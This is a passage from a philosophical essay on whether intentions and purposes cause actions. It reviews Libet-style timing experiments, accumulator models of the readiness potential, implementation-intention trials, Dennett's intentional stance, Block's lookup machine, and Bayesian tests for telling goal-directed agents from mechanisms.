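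She is right that the argument from conservation has a gap, but the argument from physiology does not depend on energy. If a mental event made any difference to which nerves fired, nerves would sometimes behave differently from what their physical states would lead us to expect. As Papineau remarks, physicists could then look for anomalies inside people's heads, but nobody has found one. However, no study has followed all the nerves involved in a whole action, so the evidence comes from studying parts of the body and assuming that nothing new happens when they work together.

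John Dupré (1995), in *The Solution to the Problem of the Freedom of the Will*, thinks we have no right to assume that physical causes suffice. He denies that there are complete laws, whether deterministic or probabilistic. He does not rely on quantum mechanics, because laws that fixed exact probabilities for everything would still leave nothing for a person to contribute. In his view, when he reaches for a glass of water, an electron in his finger moves because he is reaching, and he sees no reason to suppose that laws about particles are enough to determine where it goes.

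Dupré argues mainly that the evidence for exact laws comes from very simple systems, such as the solar system, or from very carefully controlled ones. Machines do not strengthen the case for such laws, because their reliability has to be engineered. Someone who understood the principle of a car engine and tried to build one from coffee cans, petrol and toilet plungers would not get an engine. Most of an engine's parts are there to stop it from doing the many other things it might do. Dupré concludes that order is rare in nature, and that people are unusually rich sources of it rather than exceptions to it.

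This reversal of the usual picture of people and comets is appealing, but Dupré underestimates the evidence that physical laws hold in complicated cases. He cites the lack of a general solution to the problem of three bodies attracting one another as a sign that Newton's laws are untested in such cases. Yet in 1758 Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated, step by step, how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet, and they were wrong by only about a month. Physicists have since used quantum mechanics to calculate the properties of small atoms and molecules very precisely. The laws continue to hold as we add bodies, in the cases where we can do the calculations.

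The electron in his finger doesn't require a gap in physics either. The atoms around it pull it along, and those atoms are part of a hand that is reaching for a glass. "It moved because he was reaching" can be true without competing with the physical explanation, just as "she pecked because it was red" doesn't compete with "she pecked because it was scarlet".

The case for completeness is therefore strong but inductive, and it is weakest for whole brains. If Dupré were right, materialism would be false even in the modest sense that physical facts determine all the others. But a gap in physical causes would not by itself show that purposes explain anything, since whatever filled it might have no connection with what the woman wanted. If there is no gap, her desire can still explain her reach, provided she has it early enough to make a difference. Experimenters have tried to measure whether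 intentions do come early enough.

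## What do experiments show about whether intentions bring about actions?

To test whether an intention comes early enough to cause a movement, an experimenter has to time both the intention and the brain activity that leads to the movement. The brain activity is easier to time. In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that a slow change in voltage, the readiness potential, appears on the scalp a second or more before people move of their own accord. The physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people are already aware of wanting to move when this change begins.

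### The spot on the clock

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) studied six students but could not use much of one student's data. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. Most of the instructions encouraged them to let the urge come by itself, without planning. After each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. The researchers averaged the voltage over 40 movements at a time because they could not measure the potential reliably in a single trial.

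| Event | Average time before the muscles became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning | 1,025 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series with no planning | 535 milliseconds |
| Student reports first feeling the urge | 204 milliseconds |
| Student reports actually moving | 86 milliseconds |

In the spontaneous series, the potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously.

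The students' reports were not perfectly accurate. They reported moving at a time before their muscles became active, and on average they reported feeling a faint pulse to the hand 47 milliseconds too early. But errors of that size are too small to explain a gap of 350 milliseconds.

A better reply is that causalists can accept that earlier brain activity causes intentions, since they claim only that intentions cause movements. Even on Libet's figures, the urge came about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active. Causalism would be in serious trouble if the urge had regularly come afterwards.

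Alfred Mele also doubts that the students had decided anything when the potential began. He suggests that the potential might reflect an urge, or a process that sometimes leads to an intention. He points to an experiment in which people flexed as soon as they heard a sound, which took them about 230 milliseconds. If an intention to flex now can move the muscles that quickly, Libet's students may have formed theirs at about the time they reported.

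Before the spot started moving, the participants had also agreed to flex a wrist. The 2026 review *The performance of mind* makes this point, and argues that only awareness of the exact moment of moving comes late. This seems right, because a student who had not agreed to take part would not have flexed a wrist 40 times.

Libet thought that people could still veto a movement after the readiness potential had begun. *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) cites later work confirming that a movement may not take place even after the brain has begun to initiate it. However, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, found that earlier brain activity in 13 people also predicted whether they would hold back a key press. So a veto has causes in the brain too. This is a problem only for someone who thinks decisions must be uncaused.

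### Predicting left or right

The readiness potential might show only that a person is getting ready to do something. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues therefore gave people a choice between two buttons. They scanned 14 people and analysed the results of 12. Each person watched a stream of letters that changed every half second, pressed the left or right button when they felt the urge, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On about nine trials in ten, the reported decision came within a second of the press.

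A computer program learned to use patterns of brain activity in the scans to predict which button a person would press. Activity in two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one towards the back, predicted the choice seven seconds before the person reported making it. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind the activity of neurons, so the researchers estimated that the true lead was up to ten seconds.

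The early predictions were right no more than about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Scanners are crude, so a better instrument might do better. But a slight leaning towards one option would give the same result, even if no decision had been made. Someone who knows that a friend slightly prefers coffee to tea might guess her order correctly 60 per cent of the time, but this would not show that she had ordered before she reached the counter. John-Dylan Haynes, the senior researcher, said in a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that the team did not yet know where the final decision is made, or whether a person could still reverse what these brain regions had prepared.

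More recently, Jeay-Bizot reported in *From intention to action* that when people's decisions feel spontaneous to them, the early signals do not reveal which option they will choose. He concluded that nobody has yet shown that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them.

### A slow rise that nobody decided on

Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the readiness potential may not reflect a decision at all. Their model works like this:

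1. When a trial begins, the person's general aim of moving at some point soon raises activity in the motor system towards a threshold.
2. The activity also leaks away, so this push is not enough to reach the threshold.
3. Random fluctuations move the activity up and down. Because its level at each moment depends on its level just before, it drifts and does not jump about.
4. Sooner or later a fluctuation carries the activity over the threshold, and the person moves about 150 milliseconds later.

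In the model, the activity *x* changes in each short time Δ*t* by (0.11 − 0.5*x*)Δ*t* plus a random amount. Without the random part, *x* would rise and level off at 0.22, where 0.5*x* equals 0.11. The threshold is 0.298, so *x* cannot reach it without the random part.

The slow rise comes from how experimenters analyse the data. They take the few seconds before each movement, line up the recordings at the moment of moving, and average them. Well before the movement, the activity was drifting up on some trials and down on others, and these drifts cancel out. Just before it, the activity was high on every trial, since otherwise the person would not have moved, so the average climbs. Averaging a river's level before each of a hundred floods would give a similar curve, even if the water had risen and fallen unpredictably before each one. It would also leave out the times when the river almost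 reached the top of its banks and then fell.

Schurger and his colleagues tested 16 people on Libet's task and could use the voltage recordings of 14. They fitted the model to how long people waited before moving, and the fitted model then produced a curve that closely matched the readiness potential. They also interrupted people with clicks at random times, having told them to press a button as soon as they heard one. If activity is always drifting, people should respond fastest when a click comes while activity is near the threshold. The fastest third of responses did follow a slow change in voltage that had begun before the click, although people could not have predicted the click.

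This is good evidence for the model, but Schurger and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove the potential is only drifting noise. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) found that recordings became more alike from trial to trial before actions people started themselves than before instructed ones, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. Others have shown that a steady climb, with a different slope on each trial, can also produce the average curve.

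If the model is right, the timing of a movement by one of Libet's students is like the timing of an earthquake, in that a small disturbance pushes a system over a threshold it was already close to. But the student's motor system is close to the threshold because the student intends to flex a wrist, whereas no intention brings a fault close to slipping. In Dretske's terms, the intention would be a structuring cause and the disturbance the triggering cause. Schurger and his colleagues give the example of someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. She will reach for it sooner or later because she wants to drink it, but noise may explain why she reaches now and not half a second later.

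### Asking people whether they were about to move

Some researchers now interrupt people to ask what they were doing, instead of using Libet's clock. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) recruited 24 students and analysed the recordings of 20. The students pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. If they heard a tone before pressing, they had to keep still and then say whether they had been preparing to press.

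The voltage before the tone was the same whether the students said yes or no. The data were about 11 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. The voltage did change before the tone on trials where the tone came too late for the student to stop. When the researchers counted those trials as "yes" answers, their result resembled that of an earlier experiment, which had seemed to link the potential to awareness of preparing.

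Their best explanation is that people answer by checking what the activity does just after the tone. *Tuning into the brain* (2025) draws on five earlier experiments to argue that the readiness potential may sometimes trigger reports of intention rather than the action. Both proposals give reason to doubt that these reports show when an intention began.

### Choices that matter

Libet's students had no reason to flex their wrists at one moment rather than another. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared choices of this kind with choices people had reasons for. The researchers showed people pairs of charities and analysed the results of 18 participants. In some blocks, participants chose which charity should get $1,000. In others, both charities got $500 whichever key the participant pressed.

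People took 2.3 seconds on average over choices that mattered and 1.0 second over arbitrary ones. Their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time when the choice mattered and 52 per cent when it was arbitrary. A clear readiness potential came before arbitrary presses, but it was absent, or at least much smaller, before presses that mattered. This difference remained when the researchers compared each person's faster choices that mattered with their slower arbitrary ones. A later signal, which reflects preparation to move a particular hand, was the same for both kinds of choice.

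So the readiness potential does not seem to be necessary for every voluntary action, and results about wrist-flexing may not apply to a woman deciding who should have the last glass of water. But Maoz and colleagues did not ask people when they had decided, and they say their results do not show that consciousness plays a larger role in serious choices. Other brain activity presumably precedes those choices too.

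The 2026 study *Action fluency and conscious intention* explains the field's slow progress by noting that most experiments have looked at only one of the several features that help make an action voluntary. These features include spontaneity, the lack of an immediate outside trigger, and being done for a reason. The actions in Libet's task are largely spontaneous and untriggered, but participants have very little reason for them.

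### Feeling without moving, and moving without feeling

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery (*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, 2009). A current in the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied moving.

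In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Wegner emphasised cases in which people misjudge whether they are causing an action. In the 1850s, Michael Faraday showed that people at séances were themselves pushing the tables they thought spirits were moving. Wegner and Thalia Wheatley produced the opposite mistake, in which people felt they had intended something that another person did. A volunteer and an accomplice moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects, while the volunteer heard words through headphones. Sometimes the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on, say, a swan. Volunteers were more likely to feel that they had intended the stop if they had heard "swan" a few seconds before it than if they had heard the word half a minute before or just afterwards.

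Wegner concluded that we infer that a thought caused an action when the thought comes just before the action and fits it, and no other cause is obvious. He thought unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action. He compared the experience of willing to a ship's compass, which shows where the ship is heading but does not steer it.

His experiments show that the feeling of having done something is fallible. But causalists say that intentions cause actions, not that this feeling does. The volunteers had not intended to stop on the swan, but mistakenly thought they had. People are also sometimes wrong about what they see, and we don't conclude that nobody ever sees anything. Desmurget's patients show that an urge can occur without a movement and a movement without an urge. They don't show that the two are unconnected when a person picks up a glass.

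*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) describes a paralysed man with 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. When a computer detected that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his muscles and the hand closed. On average, neurons in that area began to fire at about the time he said he had formed the intention, give or take 120 milliseconds. He is a real-life counterpart of Jane in Sehon's example, whose paralysed finger is moved by a computer. We know that the activity the computer detects leads to the movement, because engineers built the link and the researchers could control it.

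The experiment also gives a reason to doubt the times people report for their intentions using a clock. When the researchers switched off the stimulation, so that the man intended to close his hand but it did not move, he timed his intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than when the hand did move. What happened after the intention seems to have affected when he thought it had occurred. However, the experiment tested only one man, and he timed even his movements nearly half a second too early.

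### Changing what people intend

The timing studies mostly observe intentions as they arise. On Woodward's account of causation, a better test would be to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes.

People tend to do what they intend. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) cites a review of 422 studies, with 82,107 participants, in which intentions accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. That is a strong connection, but it does not show that intentions cause behaviour, because something else might produce both. For example, people with more free time might intend to exercise more and also exercise more.

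In trials of implementation intentions, all the participants may have the same goal, but the experimenters ask only some of them to decide when, where and how they will pursue it. The plan usually takes the form "if I am in this situation, then I will do that". *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a meta-analysis from 2006, combined 94 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of those without one.

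A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 such tests found effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66 for thoughts, feelings and behaviour. By the same calculation, the lowest figure means the average planner did better than about 61 per cent of the others. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

Mele regards such trials as some of the best evidence that conscious intentions matter. One of his examples is an experiment with women who wanted to examine their breasts for lumps during the next month. The experimenters asked one group to write down when and where they would do it. All the women in that group did the examination, compared with 53 per cent of the others, and nearly all did it at the time and place they had chosen. It would be hard to explain why they kept to their plans so closely if the request had merely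 reminded them or made them keener.

Someone could use the exclusion argument to say that the women's brain states alone caused their actions, and the trials provide little evidence on that question. To test whether awareness itself makes a difference, we would need people who had formed the same plans without being aware of them, and it is hard to see how an experimenter could arrange that.

The trials also concern plans that people make hours or weeks ahead, whereas Libet studied the urge to move in the last half second before a movement. A woman's plan could therefore cause her to examine herself on Tuesday evening even if she becomes aware of starting only after her brain has begun to move her hand.

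### What a trial would count as a success

Experiments can therefore show whether forming an intention changes what people do, and roughly how long before a movement the relevant brain activity occurs. The planning trials are hard to reconcile with Sehon's view that reasons do not cause actions. He could reply that the experimenters gave the women a more specific purpose, and that this purpose explains the examinations without causing them. But the behaviour changed when the experimenters changed the purpose, which is what we find when one thing causes another.

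The experiments are less of a problem for Wilson, because his main claim is about reduction. A trial that recorded only whether the glass fell would count Mele's nervous philosopher, whose shaking hand knocks it over, as a success. The experimenters could discover that he didn't do it on purpose, perhaps by moving the glass. But Wilson and the causalists would expect the same result from that test, and would still disagree about whether knocking over a glass on purpose consists in anything more than the right kind of causation.

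## Is purpose in the behaviour or only in the way we interpret it?

If we know that the woman is thirsty and has seen the water, we can predict that she will pick up the glass without knowing anything about her brain. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on predictions like this one. Roughly, he held that to have beliefs and desires is to be something whose behaviour people can reliably predict by supposing that it has them. If he was right, the woman has a purpose because we can predict what she does so well by supposing that she wants a drink, and we don't need to find the right kind of cause.

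### Three ways to predict what a thing will do

Dennett distinguished three ways of making predictions, which he called "stances". In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of physics, as Clairaut did with Halley's comet.

In the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what its makers, or natural selection, designed it to do. If we set a thermostat to 20 degrees, we expect the furnace to come on when the room gets colder than that, even if we don't know what is inside the thermostat. If the thermostat is broken, the prediction fails, and we have to look at its parts.

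Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, quote Dennett's description of the intentional stance as treating a thing "as if it were a rational agent". We work out what it should believe, given what it has seen, and what it should want, given what it needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Sehon interprets people in a similar way to find out what their purposes are, but Dennett thinks that having a purpose is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

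We can take the intentional stance towards anything, but it doesn't always help. If we say that a comet wants to go round the sun, we still need physics to explain why it wants to follow exactly this ellipse. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about a falling stone. Seismologists can't use physics to predict when a fault will slip, but supposing that the fault wants relief from the strain doesn't help them either.

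The thermostat is a borderline case. Dennett thought it was about the simplest artefact we could treat as having beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues explain that "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A mechanical description of a program that plays the board game go is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

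The intentional stance helps even more with the woman. Dennett imagined a Martian who could predict everything people do from the motions of their particles. A woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation, so the listener's success looks like magic to him. Dennett concluded that a Martian who knew only the physics would be missing something real.

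Predictions of this kind can be genuine, even though we can always revise our view of what someone wanted. Hauser (1992), in *Act, Aim, and Unscientific Explanation*, discusses a loan officer who expects a borrower to repay because he intends to, knows how to and is able to. If he doesn't repay, and nothing prevented him, she concludes that he did not really intend to or that he changed his mind, not that she has found an exception to a law. Her prediction was still genuine, because she had evidence of his intentions beforehand, such as what he told her and whether he had a job. With the comet, our only evidence of what it wants would be where it goes.

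### Is purpose a useful fiction?

A method can give good predictions even if it describes something that doesn't exist. Navigators can find their position by supposing that the stars are fixed to a huge sphere turning around the Earth, but there is no such sphere. Place (1973), in *Mentalism and the Explanation of Behaviour*, argued that words like "want" and "believe" serve mainly to explain and predict what people do. Those words might work well for this even if eliminativists are right that nobody wants or believes anything.

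In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett replied that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the facts more briefly than by listing them one at a time. His examples were pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots, which show five black squares with white squares between them. Suppose a faulty printer gets 1 per cent of the dots wrong. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 binary digits. We could instead describe the squares and list the nine mistakes. Ten digits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots, so the mistakes take only 90 digits, and the description of the squares is short. If the printer gets half the dots wrong at random, this saves nothing, because the squares have disappeared.

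Someone who doesn't notice the squares in the first picture has missed something that is there. Similarly, "she is getting a drink" sums up much of what the woman does with glasses, taps and jugs, even though she sometimes forgets why she went to the kitchen.

This is a good answer to the charge that observers invent purposes. But the navigators' sphere also gives a brief and accurate description of a real pattern in how the stars appear to move, even though the sphere doesn't exist. So Dennett's argument shows that there is a real pattern in the woman's behaviour, but not that she has a desire that produces it. He did not think the pattern required a separate inner state for each desire. A pattern isn't enough for a causalist, who thinks that Larry went to Gus's because one of his desires moved him and the other didn't.

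Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be nothing to settle which was right. This is plausible for Rosenberg's frog, which may be after flies or just small dark things. It is harder to accept for someone who poisoned Charles, perhaps out of pity or perhaps to get him out of the way.

### A machine that looks everything up

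In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would talk like an intelligent person but, in his view, be no more intelligent than a toaster. Its programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line.

We can imagine a similar robot in the kitchen. It has a table that lists the movement the woman would make next, given anything the robot might have seen and felt so far. The robot reaches for the glass, puts it down if it contains vinegar, and goes to the tap if the jug is empty. The intentional stance works as well for the robot as for the woman. But nothing in the robot seems to want water, since it only looks up the right entry and makes the movement listed there.

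Nobody could build such a machine. A conversation with 30 turns, and 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, could go 10⁹⁰ different ways, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett thought this mattered a great deal, because anything that could really hold such a conversation would have to work far more efficiently than by looking up its answers.

That seems right, and it makes predictability excellent evidence that something has beliefs and desires. But Dennett's claim was about what it is to have them, and an impossible machine may be a good counterexample to a claim of that kind. If a defender replies that the robot's behaviour makes sense only because its programmers worked out what a thirsty woman would do, they concede the objection, because they imply that the robot can be predictable in the third way without having purposes of its own.

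We couldn't tell the robot from the woman by watching them, but we could by changing what is inside them. If a surgeon could remove the woman's desire for water, she would stop reaching for glasses, turning on taps and asking for jugs. If an engineer changed one entry in the robot's table, the robot would make one different movement in one exact situation. The woman seems to have a state that controls many movements, which the robot lacks. So Block seems to be right that having a purpose depends partly on what produces the behaviour. If so, purpose does not depend on who is interpreting the behaviour.

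### How readily people see purposes

People are quick to see purposes, even where there are none. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened, and only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described living things, usually people, who chased one another, fought and hid.

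Infants expect goals too. György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a large one, and repeated this until the infants lost interest. Then they removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle kept jumping than when it went straight across, although they had already seen the jump many times. Infants who had instead watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way showed no such difference. Researchers usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the first group seems to have expected the circle to take the shortest available route to its goal.

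Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, repeatedly showed infants a person reaching for one of two toys and then swapped the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the new toy than when she reached to the new place for the old toy. They did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy.

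Scheffler's problem of several goals arises here, because before the swap the reach was equally good evidence that the person wanted this toy and that she wanted whatever was in this place. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, don't seem to favour either interpretation. But Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that they soon learn which goal is right if they see someone reach for the same toy wherever it is, or to the same place whatever is there. So infants don't seem to need experience of reaching for things themselves to work out the goal of someone else's reach.

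Adults sometimes accept purposes for natural events as well. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen and colleagues asked physicists, chemists and geologists to judge sentences such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had only 3.2 seconds per sentence accepted false purposes 14 percentage points more often than those who could take their time, but their error rate on other sentences was only 3 points higher.

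Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, gave the same task to 105 students in Beijing, with a limit of 5.3 seconds. The increases were 14 points for false purposes and 6 for other sentences. The students believed very little in gods, and those who believed more were no more likely to accept false purposes. *Means to an end*, a study of moral judgement, also found that people accept more false purposes when hurried, but Rottman and colleagues mention one unpublished study that failed to find the effect.

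Kelemen thinks these results show that explaining things by purpose is people's default, and that education teaches them to suppress it but not to give it up. In *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, Roberts, Handley and Polito doubt that the method can show this. They tested 273 people online and analysed the answers of the 200 who met the usual standards for accuracy and speed.

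| Sentences | Wrongly accepted with no time limit | Wrongly accepted in 3.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| False purposes in nature | 38% | 55% |
| Other false statements, such as "Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark" | 5% | 14% |

Time pressure roughly doubled the odds of accepting a false claim of purpose in nature, but roughly tripled the odds of accepting one of the other false statements. So hurrying may just make people accept more false statements of every kind. Roberts and colleagues also found that people with no time limit took as long to accept false claims of purpose as to reject them, about four and a half seconds. If accepting them were the default, we would expect it to be faster.

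This is a serious problem for the claim about a default. But even people with plenty of time accepted 38 per cent of the false purposes, which also needs explaining. Perhaps some of them took "so that animals can breathe" to mean only that animals depend on the oxygen. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) suggest that people find explanations by purpose appealing when a thing's form seems to suit the supposed function. On that view, people are using a clue that works well for hearts and corkscrews but sometimes misleads them.

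It is less clear that people see purposes in earthquakes. Other researchers later reused twenty of the false statements about purpose from the 2013 study, and none of them mentions an earthquake or a comet. The closest are "Hurricanes circulate seawater in order to gather energy" and a sentence about why the Earth goes round the sun.

Even if people did think that earthquakes happen for a purpose, they could still be right to see purpose in one another's behaviour, just as someone who sees faces in clouds also sees real faces. But their mistake about earthquakes would show that a strong impression of purpose is not enough to establish that the purpose is real, and that we need some other way to check.

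### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues propose to test whether behaviour is purposive by comparing two hypotheses about the thing that produces it. The first is that it is a "device", which responds to its situation according to some rule. The second is that it is an "agent", which usually does whatever would best achieve some goal. They then apply Bayes' rule, by which the behaviour supports whichever hypothesis made it more probable.

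In a simplified version of their test, a dot moves up, down, left or right on a grid that contains four balloons.

- **Goal:** the dot is heading for one of the balloons, each equally likely at the start, and at every step it makes the best move with probability 0.9.
- **Mechanism:** the dot always makes the same move in the same situation, but we don't know the rule, so in each new situation all four moves are equally likely.

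| What the dot does | Probability if it has a goal | Probability if it is a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest route round some obstacles to a balloon, in six moves and six different situations | ¼ × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.13 | (¼)⁶ ≈ 0.00024 |
| Goes straight down a corridor to a balloon in six moves, always in the same situation | ¼ × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.13 | ¼ = 0.25 |
| Goes round a four-move circle six times | Less than one in a trillion | (¼)⁴ ≈ 0.004 |

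The route round the obstacles is about 540 times more probable if the dot has a goal than if it follows a mechanism. If we first thought the two hypotheses equally likely, we should now be 99.8 per cent sure that it has a goal. The straight path slightly favours a mechanism, even though it ends at a balloon, because the first move reveals the rule for all the others. The circle strongly favours a mechanism, since half of its moves take the dot further from any given balloon.

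The researchers' own version allows for more kinds of rule and error, but it gives similar results. When they moved a triangle directly to a balloon, the path was about 940 times more probable if the triangle had a goal than if it followed a mechanism. Going in circles for 25 steps favoured a mechanism by more than 200 million to one. A clumsy route of 66 steps instead of 36 still favoured a goal, because reaching the balloon at all was hard.

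The result can depend heavily on which goals the observer considers. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon, changed direction before reaching it, and went to another. When the goal hypothesis allowed for a change of mind, the odds favoured it over the mechanism hypothesis by about 700 trillion to one. Without that allowance, they favoured the mechanism hypothesis by about a trillion to one. Similarly, an observer who assumed that people want only food and drink might conclude that the hunger striker had no goal.

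Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the probability subjective. But that doesn't make purposes subjective. A doctor's estimate of the chance that a patient has malaria also depends on which diseases the doctor has thought of, even though the patient either has malaria or doesn't.

More recently, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) proposed that agents are systems that would change how they act if they were aware that their actions affected the world differently, a definition that *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts. The woman meets this condition, because she would leave the glass alone if she learned that it held vinegar. A thermostat does not meet it, because if it were wired to a cooler, it would go on cooling a room that was already too cold. But the robot with the table would behave just as the woman does, because its table has an entry for being told about the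 vinegar.
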